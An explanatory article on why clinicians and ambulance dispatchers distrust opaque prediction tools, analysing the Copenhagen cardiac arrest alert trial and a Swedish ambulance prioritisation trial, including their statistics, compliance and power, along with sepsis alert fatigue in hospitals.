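# Distrust of Opaque Prediction Tools Among Clinicians and Dispatchers, and What It Does to Trial Results

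## How clinical prediction tools work and what makes some of them opaque

Clinical prediction tools are computer programs or scoring rules that estimate how likely a patient is to have, or soon develop, a dangerous condition. Hospitals use them to find patients who are getting worse, and ambulance dispatch centres use them to sort emergency calls. The tool produces a number or a warning, and a nurse, doctor or dispatcher generally decides what to do about it, which is why these tools are called "clinical decision support" in the medical literature.

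Some clinical prediction tools are simple enough to work out on paper. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) assigns points to vital signs such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness, and a nurse adds up the points. Other tools use machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to a large number of past cases with known outcomes. These models can use far more information than a points score can, but their users often cannot see how they get from a patient's data to an output. A model whose workings users cannot see is called opaque, or a black box.

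Staff may distrust an opaque tool and ignore it. A trial can then find no benefit even if the predictions were good, and readers must work out whether the model failed, staff did not use it, or the trial lacked the statistical power to detect a benefit. Two ambulance dispatch trials, one in Copenhagen and one in central Sweden, are fairly clear examples of this problem.

### From a call to a decision

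The Copenhagen tool is designed only to detect cardiac arrest during calls to the emergency number 112. The caller in these cases is always a bystander. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) note in *To explain or not to explain?* that survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without chest compressions.

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes how the system processes the sound of a call in two stages. First, a neural network (a model built from many layers of simple calculations, whose settings the computer adjusts during training) turns the audio into text. A second model, a classifier, then uses the text to predict whether the call concerns a cardiac arrest. The developers trained the system on recordings of earlier calls.

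Throughout the call, the software recalculates the probability of cardiac arrest every second from everything the caller and dispatcher have said so far (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). If the probability passes a preset threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher can ignore the alert or respond by sending an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician on board.

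Someone has to choose that threshold in advance. Lowering it catches more arrests but gives dispatchers more false alarms, and raising it has the opposite effects.

The Swedish tool works from text, and it answers a different question. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested it in situations where several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance had become free. Its input consists of the nurse's typed notes and the answers to a structured interview, along with details such as the patient's age and the time of the call. From these the model estimates four probabilities:

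- that the ambulance crew's first examination will find something abnormal
- that the crew will drive to hospital with lights and sirens
- that the crew will give treatment on the way
- that the patient will enter hospital within 72 hours or die within 30 days

The software combines the four inputs into one risk score, with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1. The screen marks the waiting patient with the highest score, however low, because there is no alarm threshold. The mark is red if the model's confidence is high and orange if it is low. The dispatcher then confers with the nurses who took the calls and sends the ambulance to the patient they judge to be in greatest need, whether or not the screen marked that patient.

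### How often an alert is right

Three figures describe the accuracy of a tool that raises alerts. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of non-cases that trigger no alert. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. This is the figure that dispatchers experience, because they see the alerts but not the thousands of calls in which the software correctly raised none.

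A tool can do well on sensitivity and specificity and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alert. Blomberg and colleagues ran the Copenhagen software on 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a cardiac arrest that a national registry later confirmed. Sensitivity was 85.0% and specificity 97.4%. Those percentages imply roughly the following counts:

| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | Total |
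|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 944 | 4,366 | 5,310 |
| No alert | 166 | 163,573 | 163,739 |
| Total | 1,110 | 167,939 | 169,049 |

Of 5,310 alerts, 944 are correct, which gives a positive predictive value of 17.8%. Most alerts are false because there are about 150 ordinary calls for every cardiac arrest, so wrongly flagging only 2.6% of ordinary calls produces far more alerts than correctly flagging 85% of cardiac arrests. That is about eleven alerts a day for the whole dispatch centre over the sixteen months of the study, about two of them correct.

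The general formula makes the role of rarity plain. Prevalence here means the share of all calls that are real cases:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At the Copenhagen prevalence of 0.66%, about 18% of the software's alerts are correct. If one call in ten were a cardiac arrest, the same sensitivity and specificity would raise that share to 78%. For rare events, the share depends mostly on specificity, and small changes have a large effect. Raising specificity from 97.4% to 99.4% would make about half of the Copenhagen alerts correct. The dispatchers had a specificity of 99.6%, and 55.8% of the calls they identified as cardiac arrests were correct. They missed more arrests than the software did, with a sensitivity of 77.5%.

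A positive predictive value can also be high largely because the condition is common. *A classification model for the telephonic triage of low acuity abdominal complaints*, a South African study, reports a positive predictive value of 94.55% for a model that picks out callers with minor abdominal trouble. That is far higher than 17.8%, but 90.4% of the callers had minor trouble, so labelling every caller "minor" would have been right 90.4% of the time. The model's specificity was 50%, so it labelled half of the serious cases as minor.

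So a tool with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. In Copenhagen, an alert raises the chance that a call involves cardiac arrest from 0.66% to about 18%, a 27-fold increase. Because cardiac arrest kills within minutes, an 18% chance may well be worth acting on, depending on the consequences of a false alarm and what else the dispatcher has already heard.

### Where opacity comes from

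According to Amann and colleagues, the system in Copenhagen did not show dispatchers which part of the conversation had triggered an alert or how confident the model was. A dispatcher who wondered whether an alert was false therefore could not tell what had set it off.

Hildt reports that Jenna Burrell divides the reasons a model can be opaque into secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and complexity. A company or a state may deliberately keep a model secret. A model may be open to anyone, but its users may lack the training to read it. Or the model may be so complex that even specialists cannot follow how it reaches a particular output. Publishing a model removes the secrecy, and training gives users the knowledge to read it, but neither helps much with complexity.

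The two dispatch tools show why it helps to separate secrecy from complexity. A private company, Corti, makes the Copenhagen tool, according to the World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018), so trade secrecy could play some part there. But even if the whole neural network were published, a dispatcher would see only an unreadable mass of numbers. The Swedish tool isn't secret, because Spangler and colleagues put its source code online under an open licence. However, the model has 2,367 predictor variables, 1,432 of which record single words or pairs of words from the nurses' notes. Its method, gradient boosting, adds up the results of many small decision trees. Someone with patience can read one tree, but nobody on a dispatch desk can read all of them together while an ambulance is waiting.

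Secrecy can also hide the fact that a few simple rules would predict just as well. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information per person, but Rudin reports that three short rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict equally well.

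Rudin also describes a practical problem with opacity that applies to medicine. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. Similarly, a dispatcher may hear something worrying or reassuring in the caller's voice but be unable to tell whether the model already accounts for it. She should adjust for it only if the model does not, because otherwise she would count it twice.

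### Readable models and added explanations

People often use "explainable AI" for two different technical ways of dealing with a model's complexity. One is to build a model that is interpretable by design, so that the user can read the actual calculation. Rudin describes this as restricting the model's form, for instance by using few variables or by requiring that the risk may only rise as a certain measurement rises. Short decision trees and simple regression formulas are the usual examples, and the South African model is a decision tree.

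The other approach keeps the black box and adds a second model to explain it. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods. LIME builds a simple model that imitates the complex one on cases similar to a given case, then uses it to show how much each feature of that case contributed to the prediction. For an emergency call, such a method might highlight the words that raised the predicted probability.

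Part of Rudin's objection to adding a second model to explain a black box is that the explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if the second model matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first. An explanation that matches the black box in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. The second model can also imitate the original's outputs well while using different information. Hildt gives a medical example in which Shad and colleagues trained three neural networks to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and applied LIME to each. The explanations partly overlapped, but for each network LIME also highlighted brain regions that it did not highlight for the others, although a doctor would expect the same disease to show in much the same places.

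The usual argument against always using readable models is that they are less accurate, and Hildt counts most of the best-performing models among the opaque ones. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, where she finds that simple and complex methods usually perform about the same. Her argument seems stronger for tools that start from interview answers than for those that start from raw sound, which has no ready-made features to put into a short formula. Amann and colleagues add that a readable model stays readable only while it is small, since a decision tree with thousands of branches is in practice a black box.

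### Trust, and what staff actually do

Researchers in this field distinguish trusting a tool, which means expecting it to be right, from relying on it, which means letting its output shape a decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude, which researchers measure by asking people, and reliance as behaviour, which they can observe. Staff may therefore do what a tool recommends without trusting it.

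Agreement means that a person's decision matches the tool's output, whether or not they saw that output. Compliance means that the person saw a recommendation and followed it, and an override means that they saw it and decided otherwise.

A nurse may have little trust in her hospital's warning tool, thinking it is mostly noise, but still comply fully because policy requires her to call a doctor at every alert. A colleague may trust the tool but spend a whole night too busy to look at the screen. If his decisions happen to match the model's, he agrees with it without relying on it.

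Dispatchers in Copenhagen were in a position close to the nurse's. As Amann and colleagues describe the protocol, a dispatcher who got an alert had to ask the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, and could then disregard the alert. Under that protocol, a dispatcher who did not trust the software could follow up every alert and still override nearly all of them. Blomberg and colleagues describe a looser arrangement, in which the dispatcher could simply ignore the alert.

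Agreement with a tool is easy to count, but on its own it is a poor measure of the tool's influence. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers who could see the model's choice sent the ambulance to that patient in 80.9% of cases. Spangler and colleagues also recorded the model's choice in cases where the screen did not show it, and there the dispatchers picked the same patient 54.0% of the time. The average comparison involved a little over two patients, so a random pick would match the model nearly half the time. The tool's influence is the difference between the two rates, about 27 percentage points.

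Laboratory studies can measure influence more directly by asking people for a decision, showing them the advice, and counting how often they switch. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Neither agreement nor switching measures whether people were right to follow the advice. A dispatcher on a live call cannot reasonably stop to record a first opinion, so a field study needs a comparison group that works without the tool's output.

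A randomised trial provides that group by randomly assigning some calls or patients to the tool and the rest to ordinary care, so the two groups, or arms, should otherwise differ only by luck. An intention-to-treat analysis then compares the arms as assigned, whatever the staff did with the tool. An alert that a dispatcher saw and ignored therefore still counts towards the tool's result.

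## Two randomised trials in ambulance dispatch centres

Researchers have run very few trials of this kind in ambulance dispatch. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) covers 62 studies of how dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest, and only the Copenhagen trial was randomised. The Swedish trial followed in March 2026. The Copenhagen alerts brought no statistically significant improvement, while the Swedish ranking brought a modest improvement that only just reached significance.

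### The recordings from 2014

The Copenhagen trial grew out of a study of old recordings. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran the software on 108,607 emergency calls from 2014. They counted 918 cardiac arrests, excluding those witnessed by an ambulance crew and those in which someone had started resuscitation before calling. The dispatchers had recognised 72.4% of these at the time, and the software flagged 84.1%.

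| | Dispatcher recognised the arrest | Dispatcher missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged the call | 655 | 117 | 772 |
| Software did not flag it | 10 | 136 | 146 |
| Total | 665 | 253 | 918 |

The software flagged 117 cardiac arrests that the dispatchers missed, while the dispatchers recognised only 10 that the software missed. A dispatcher who combined the software's alerts with her own judgement could therefore recognise many more arrests, though with more false alarms. The software was also faster, with a median time to recognition of 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers.

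In 13.2% of the 117 missed calls, the dispatcher did not bring up whether the patient was conscious, compared with 3.8% of the calls that dispatchers recognised. Blomberg and colleagues proposed using the alert to make dispatchers concentrate on breathing and consciousness.

A study of recordings can't show whether that would work. The detection figures are also based on the software's prediction at the end of each call, when it is too late to help the caller, and no dispatcher had to decide whether to trust that prediction.

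### The Copenhagen trial

The trial ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019. Of the dispatchers, 70% were nurses and 30% were paramedics, and all had six weeks of training for the job. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) reports that the lead investigator gave one-hour training sessions at four staff meetings, presenting the software, the aims of the research and the protocol for alerts. In the one-month pilot that followed, every alert appeared on screen so that most dispatchers would see one before the trial began, and the investigator was at the centre to answer questions. Dispatchers had also helped design the alert in workshops.

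Once the trial began, each time the software suspected an arrest in an eligible call, a computer randomly chose whether to display the alert or to hide it and record when it would have appeared. The same dispatchers therefore worked in both arms, and they could not tell a call with a hidden alert from one that had triggered none.

The computer randomised 5,242 calls, displaying 2,581 alerts and hiding 2,661. Zicari and colleagues put the number of dispatchers at about 65, so the average dispatcher saw about 40 alerts in sixteen months, about 33 of them false. The software was down for about a quarter of all calls because the servers were too small, so the investigators extended the trial.

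Blomberg and colleagues then excluded 4,588 of the 5,242 calls (87.5%). Of these, 4,283 were false alerts, meaning the national cardiac arrest registry had no arrest on record for the call. The other exclusions included repeat calls about the same incident, calls from the police, and arrests in which someone had started resuscitation before the call. That left 654 calls, 318 with a displayed alert and 336 with a hidden one.

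Excluding calls with false alerts is defensible if the only question is whether alerts help dispatchers recognise real arrests, since those calls had no arrest to recognise. But the main comparison then omits most of the alerts dispatchers saw, and any harm the false ones did.

Exclusions after randomisation can also unbalance the arms. The registry lists cases in which a bystander or an ambulance crew attempted resuscitation, so an alert could affect whether a case was registered. There is little sign that this happened, because 12.3% of displayed alerts and 12.6% of hidden ones remained in the analysis.

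Trained evaluators, who did not know which calls had displayed an alert, listened to the recordings and judged whether and when the dispatcher had recognised the arrest. The results were as follows:

| | Alert displayed (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | 0.15 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes | 0.90 |
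| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | 0.47 |
| Average time to those instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes | 0.82 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the alerts had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05, and all of these P values are well above that. Recognition was only part of the problem, since even with an alert on the screen, dispatchers began resuscitation instructions in fewer than two thirds of the calls.

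The published article has some inconsistencies. Blomberg and colleagues give the recognition rate with alerts as 93.1% in the text and 93.7% in the table. The 296 recognised calls are 93.1% of 318 but 93.7% of 316, so two calls may have been left out of one calculation. When reporting recognition times, they also assign the 304 recognised calls to the alert arm and the 296 to the control arm, the reverse of what they report elsewhere. An ordinary chi-squared test gives a P value of about 0.23 with 318 calls and 0.13 with 316, compared with the published 0.15. None of these inconsistencies changes the conclusion that the difference was not significant.

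The trial did not measure survival. The lead investigator told Zicari and colleagues that a trial that measured patient outcomes would have needed several centres or about eight years.

### Did the dispatchers ignore the alerts?

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that the dispatchers had apparently not complied with the alerts. They thought a sensitive model was not enough because staff also need confidence in it, and in hindsight they wished they had given the dispatchers more training. Spangler and colleagues repeat this explanation. It may well be right, but the trial supports it less than one might expect.

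Some direct evidence for it is that dispatchers in the alert arm failed to recognise 22 arrests although the screen displayed an alert. Blomberg and colleagues also mention a larger figure, 54 arrests that dispatchers would have recognised if they had heeded the software, but 32 of those were in the control arm, where dispatchers could not see the alert.

The timing is probably better evidence. Dispatchers recognised the arrest on average 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when it was hidden. If they had accepted every alert immediately, they would have saved those 20 seconds. From the published averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on speed (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 14 seconds faster to 16 seconds slower. So the dispatchers almost certainly did not accept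 alerts immediately, although a saving of 10 seconds remains possible.

The main result is much harder to interpret, because the alerts had little room to improve recognition. The analysis included only calls that the software had flagged, so perfect compliance would have meant a recognition rate of 100%. Dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5%. The alerts could therefore add at most 9.5 percentage points.

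Blomberg and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gain of 10 points, the gap between the software and the dispatchers in the 2014 recordings. This more or less assumed that dispatchers with alerts would do as well as the software, which left little room for overrides. In the event, even perfect compliance could not have produced that gain. The trial also included only 654 calls, fewer than the 712 calculated to give a power of 95%, meaning a 95% chance of a significant result if the true gain was 10 points.

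The observed difference was 2.6 points. Its confidence interval follows from the two recognition rates and the size of each arm:

standard error = √[(0.931 × 0.069 ÷ 318) + (0.905 × 0.095 ÷ 336)] ≈ 0.0214

95% confidence interval = 2.6 ± 1.96 × 2.14 ≈ −1.6 to 6.8 percentage points

At the bottom of this range, the alerts did slight harm. At the top, they helped dispatchers recognise about 70% of the arrests they would otherwise have missed, which would be a very good result for any decision aid. The best single estimate is roughly a quarter. Dispatchers missed 22 of the 318 arrests in the alert arm and would have missed about 30 at the control arm's rate, so the alerts may have prevented about eight misses.

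If dispatchers had complied moderately well, so that the alerts led them to recognise half of the arrests they would otherwise have missed, recognition would have risen by almost 5 points. A trial of this size would then have had about a 65% chance of a significant result. If the alerts had led them to recognise a third of those arrests, the chance would have been about 30%. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore rules out little beyond near-perfect compliance.

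The control rate is high partly because of how the investigators selected the calls. *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia*, which compares three capitals using data from 2016, reports that dispatchers recognised 71% of arrests in Copenhagen, 83% in Stockholm and 96% in Oslo. But those percentages cover all arrests, including ones that the software would have missed. The arrests that the software flags are also easier for people to recognise. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers recognised 72.4% of all arrests but 84.8% of those that the software flagged.

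The rise from 84.8% to 90.5% needs another explanation. The dispatchers may have improved over the years, or the trial itself may have made them think of cardiac arrest more often. One stated aim in the trial's registry entry, as Syfrah (2020) reproduces it, was to find out whether any increase in recognition came from the alerts or from the dispatchers' greater focus on cardiac arrest. But randomising single calls can't separate the two very well, because dispatchers who have become more attentive are more attentive in both arms.

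Dispatchers can improve without software. In a Danish study by Juul Grabmayr and colleagues, recognition rose from 82% to 93% after managers trained staff to follow an existing question protocol strictly on every call. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period may have contributed, but the gain was larger than any the Copenhagen alerts could have achieved in the trial.

Accounts of the alert protocol differ, which also leaves some doubt about what compliance meant. Zicari and colleagues, like Amann and colleagues, say that dispatchers had to repeat the questions about consciousness and breathing. If that was the rule, a dispatcher could comply fully, get a misleading answer from a frightened caller and still miss the arrest. Repeating the questions also takes time, so some delay after an alert would be normal. The outcome measures do not distinguish a dispatcher who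 asked again from one who never looked at the alert.

Nobody measured the dispatchers' trust in the software. The registry entry lists recognition as the primary outcome, and time to recognition, resuscitation instructions and time to those instructions as secondary outcomes, but no questionnaire about the software. Zicari and many co-authors, including two of the trial's investigators, treat lack of trust as one hypothesis that still needs checking, alongside simpler ones such as dispatchers not paying enough attention to the screen. The claim that Copenhagen's dispatchers distrusted the software is therefore a guess about why they did not comply, and the extent of their non-compliance is also very uncertain.

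### The Swedish trial

The Swedish trial, MADLAD, took place at two dispatch centres, in Uppsala and Västmanland, which together serve about half a million people with 32 ambulances at peak hours. At each centre, two or three nurses answer calls and assess patients, and one dispatcher assigns the ambulances.

Spangler and colleagues limited the trial to adults whom a nurse had judged to need an ambulance but not lights and sirens, partly because a mistake about these patients was less likely to be fatal. When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button to compare them. Before doing so, she was supposed to exclude any situation in which something other than the patients' condition would decide who got the ambulance, such as distance or a patient lying outdoors in the cold.

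Pressing the button also triggered the randomisation. The screen marked the model's choice only in the intervention arm. In both arms, the dispatcher consulted the nurses before deciding.

Spangler and colleagues judged each decision by NEWS, the points score for vital signs, calculated from the ambulance crew's first measurements. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or if the patients' scores were tied. The crews did not know which arm a patient was in. NEWS was not one of the four outcomes the model predicts, so the model had no built-in advantage over the dispatchers.

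Dispatchers started 1,845 comparisons between February 2021 and December 2024. Spangler and colleagues removed 350, nearly all because the dispatcher had compared the same patients again before sending anyone an ambulance. They removed another 250 because a patient declined to take part when they heard about the study afterwards. The remaining 1,245 comparisons involved 2,764 patients.

Dispatchers made the correct decision 62.5% of the time in the control arm and 68.3% of the time in the intervention arm, where they had the ranking. Picking patients at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, because most situations involved only two patients and ties counted as correct. Unaided dispatchers were therefore about 7 points better than chance, and dispatchers with the ranking were almost 13 points better.

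Spangler and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.28 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, P = 0.047). This is the odds of a correct decision in the intervention arm divided by the odds in the control arm, where the odds are the number of correct decisions divided by the number of incorrect ones. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect.

Two secondary measures also favoured the ranking. Dispatch decisions were correct 69.6% of the time with the ranking and 63.0% without it (P = 0.041) when judged by a composite of ambulance findings, treatment, urgent transport, hospital admission and death, though only the first centre had complete data for this measure. The average gap in NEWS between the patient who went first and those who waited was 1.08 points with the ranking and 0.62 without it, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.086).

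Decisions also seem to have been quicker. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the ranking and 202 seconds without it. Spangler and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The main result is fragile. Some patients' vital signs were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps by multiple imputation, which makes several plausible guesses at each missing value and carries the uncertainty into the final estimate. The guesses involve random numbers, and Spangler and colleagues report that changing the random generator's starting number alone can change the result from statistically significant to non-significant or back. They sensibly ask readers not to treat the P value as a yes-or-no verdict.

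The researchers also stopped the trial early, at 1,245 of the planned 1,500 situations, because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis. Stopping for that reason does not favour either arm as long as nobody has looked at the results, and they wrote the main analysis scripts before extracting the outcome data. Stopping early did reduce precision, and even the planned sample was small for the effect they expected, a rise in the share of correct decisions from 65.3% to 70.3%. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, detecting that difference with 80% power takes nearly 1,400 situations in each arm. A total of 1,500 would have given a power of about 55%, and 1,245 gave a little under 50%.

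So the Swedish trial had about an even chance of producing a significant result, even if the tool worked exactly as the researchers expected. The observed gain of 5.8 points is close to the 5 points they had predicted from pilot data, which counts in the result's favour because a lucky result from a small trial is often far larger than expected.

### Compliance in Sweden

The evidence that the ranking influenced dispatchers is much stronger than the evidence that it improved their decisions. Dispatchers picked the model's patient 27 percentage points more often with the ranking than without it, a difference far too large to be chance. The confidence intervals for the two rates were 77.7% to 83.9% with the ranking and 50.0% to 58.1% without it.

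But the dispatchers were no more likely to follow the advice when it was better. The researchers had set the cut-off between red and orange marks so that about half of the situations would fall on each side.

| Mark on the screen | Dispatchers followed it | The marked patient had the highest NEWS |
|---|---|---|
| Red (high confidence) | 81.7% | 78.5% |
| Orange (low confidence) | 80.3% | 67.4% |

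The colour was informative, since the model was right 11 percentage points more often when the mark was red than when it was orange. If dispatchers had used the colour, they would have overridden orange marks more often than red ones, but compliance differed by only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. Either they did not notice the colour or they did not know what to do with it.

This mistake may not have made decisions worse. Even the orange marks were right more often than unaided dispatchers were on average (67.4% against 62.5%), although the situations they marked may have been harder for everyone. The Swedish dispatchers relied on the tool heavily and almost uniformly, so their high compliance is not evidence of calibrated trust.

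Spangler and colleagues also checked whether compliance changed over the 46 months of the trial, since dispatchers might have got used to the tool or lost faith in it. They report no evidence of a change (P = 0.07). They estimated that the odds of compliance fell by about 2% a month, which, if real, would more than halve the odds by the end of the trial. The data are compatible with no decline, but they don't show that compliance was stable.

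### Why the results might differ

The figures for the main outcomes do not establish that the Swedish and Danish tools differed in effect. They therefore cannot show that the trials had different results because the Swedish dispatchers accepted their tool and the Danish dispatchers rejected theirs.

| | Copenhagen | Central Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Cases analysed | 654 calls | 1,245 situations |
| Correct without the tool's output | 90.5% | 62.5% |
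| Correct with it | 93.1% | 68.3% |
| Difference (95% confidence interval) | 2.6 points (−1.6 to 6.8) | 5.8 points (0.5 to 11.1) |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 1.42 (0.80 to 2.49) | 1.28 (1.00 to 1.63) |

The interval for the Swedish difference comes from a simple calculation that ignores the missing vital signs, so it is slightly too narrow. The two intervals overlap a great deal. On the odds scale, the Copenhagen estimate is larger, because going from 90.5% to 93.1% removes more than a quarter of the errors. It was not statistically significant because errors were so rare that the estimate is very imprecise. The outcomes also measure different things, so the trials can't be compared exactly on either scale.

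Users do seem to have behaved differently in the two trials, since the Swedish ranking clearly changed decisions and the Danish alerts did not clearly change anything. Distrust may explain the difference, but the tools also put their users in very different positions.

A ranking is easier for a dispatcher to accept than an alarm. The Swedish dispatcher had to send one ambulance either way, so following the ranking required no extra resources, and she would rarely find out if it had been wrong. In Copenhagen, an alert meant more work on the current call and perhaps sending a physician's vehicle. Roughly four out of five alerts were false, and the dispatcher could often discover that an alert was false within seconds by asking whether the patient was breathing.

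The Danish dispatchers also had far less time to decide. The alert came on average about 80 seconds into a call, while the dispatcher was questioning a caller who might be panicking. In the Swedish trial, patients waited a median of 45 minutes from call to dispatch, and the dispatcher could discuss the choice with colleagues first.

In the Swedish trial, the dispatcher pressed a button to request the advice after deciding that the choice between patients should depend on their medical condition. Nurses had assessed the patients, so the ranking did not contradict a judgement that the dispatcher had formed on the phone. In the Copenhagen trial, the alert appeared without the dispatcher asking for it, and it mattered most when she had listened to the caller for over a minute and did not think that this was a cardiac arrest. People are probably more reluctant to give up their own conclusions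 than to accept help with a question they haven't settled.

Finally, the Swedish tool had many more decisions to influence. Without seeing the ranking, dispatchers chose someone other than the model's patient 46% of the time, whereas dispatchers without alerts in Copenhagen missed only 9.5% of the arrests in the analysis. The possible gain in accuracy was still about the same in both trials, because the Swedish model was far from perfect. Spangler and colleagues estimate that full compliance would have made 72.2% of decisions correct, roughly 10 points above the control arm. But the Swedish trial had hundreds of cases that could show whether staff were using the tool, while the alert arm in Copenhagen had about thirty.

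## Why clinicians and dispatchers distrust the tools

The fullest account of why Copenhagen's dispatchers might have distrusted their software comes from Zicari and colleagues, who gathered about 30 specialists in fields such as computing, ethics, law and medicine. The specialists discussed the system in workshops and questioned the trial's lead investigator, but Zicari and colleagues report no interviews with dispatchers. They call the result a self-assessment because the investigators took part. They offer distrust only as a hypothesis, but in one recommendation they state as fact that the trial showed "an important lack of trust".

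*AI in dispatch centers* is a better source for dispatchers' own views. It summarizes eight rounds of interviews in Germany with 31 participants, 19 of them working dispatchers. The participants talked about AI in general, and most of the dispatchers had little idea what it might do in their work, so they described expectations more than experience. Hospital staff, by contrast, have used automatic warnings for years and can complain about particular ones.

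Clinicians and dispatchers probably don't distrust the tools because of a general dislike of technology. *Technology commitment of emergency medical service practitioners and dispatchers* reports an online survey of 510 emergency workers, including 199 dispatchers. The respondents' willingness to use new technology was moderate to high, though lower among older staff. People who fill in online questionnaires may like technology more than their colleagues do. But outright rejection of AI also seems rare among hospital staff. In *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, only 8 of 82 healthcare professionals surveyed thought that AI could play no role in sorting emergency patients.

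### False alarms and alert fatigue

People who keep responding to alarms and finding nothing wrong come to expect false alarms. Hospital staff call this alert fatigue, but the term covers two problems. Staff may get more alerts than they can follow up, or they may get few alerts but stop believing them because most are false.

*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) describes a hospital that seems to have had both problems. Penn State's medical centre in Hershey, Pennsylvania, used an automatic alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert popped up every time a doctor opened the chart of an adult patient who met certain criteria, so one patient could trigger it repeatedly. A companion program, the sepsis advisor, helped doctors order tests and treatment.

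In March 2022, Hijjawi and Ssentongo sent a questionnaire to 673 doctors in training, and 92 replied. Of the 80 who knew the alert, 62 found it unhelpful and 50 complained of alert fatigue. The 67 who did not find both tools helpful chose their reasons from a list:

| Reason | Share of the 67 |
|---|---|
| The alert appeared for patients without sepsis | 74.6% |
| The patient was already receiving treatment for sepsis | 68.7% |
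| The alert appeared too often | 67.2% |
| It appeared at the wrong moment, on opening the chart | 50.7% |
| The advisor was cumbersome | 29.9% |
| The advisor lacked important orders or tests | 6.0% |

The response rate was only 13.7%, and annoyed doctors may have been more likely to reply. Of the 80 respondents, 13 were training in paediatrics and can't have seen the alert often, because it never appeared for children. Even so, 59 of the 67 agreed with a plan to switch the alert off temporarily. Opacity is unlikely to explain their support for the plan, because the alert used fixed rules and displayed the criteria that the patient had met.

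The total number of alerts from all of a hospital's systems may matter more than the number from any one tool. A quality manager in the interview study *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* complained that most of the software there, with or without AI, produced alerts, and that staff could no longer follow them all up. Staff may therefore already be tired of alerts when a new tool is introduced. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, the most common alert in real use is a pop-up window that staff must acknowledge before they can continue working.

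Zicari and colleagues raise alert fatigue as a possible explanation in Copenhagen, since fewer than one in five alerts were correct. The number of alerts from this tool alone is unlikely to be the cause. The screen displayed only about one alert for every 65 calls the software processed, and the average dispatcher saw one about every twelve days. If false alarms were responsible, it was because they made the alerts less believable.

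The developers favoured sensitivity because they thought missing a cardiac arrest was much worse than raising a false alarm. They also tried to limit false alarms, which they expected to undermine the system's credibility. Zicari and colleagues could find no justification for the balance the developers chose.

### Alerts that repeat what staff know, or come too early

A correct alert can still be useless if the doctor already knows about the problem. More than two thirds of the dissatisfied Penn State doctors said the alert flagged sepsis they were already treating, and 27 of the 80 doctors familiar with the alert said nurses then contacted them about it as well.

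Some models are especially likely to repeat what staff already know because they learn from records of what staff do. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, the order goes into the patient's electronic record, where a model can use it as a sign of sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, which many health systems use, identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. This fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

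Something similar could happen on an emergency call. The Copenhagen software analyses both the caller's and the dispatcher's words. Zicari and colleagues point out that a dispatcher's questions can make a conversation sound like one about cardiac arrest. A dispatcher who suspects an arrest may therefore help to trigger the alert by asking about it. In the study of old recordings, the software was often only slightly faster than the dispatcher, although in some calls it was minutes faster.

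Whether an alert is redundant also depends on who gets it. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study in which 180 nurses and 107 providers (doctors and other staff who can order treatment) assessed 362 alerts from a sepsis warning system. Thirty percent of the nurses said an alert had led to a change in the patient's care, but only 9% of the providers did. The providers may already have examined the patient and made their decisions. But nurses may also count a call to the doctor as a change, so the gap doesn't prove that they trusted the system more.

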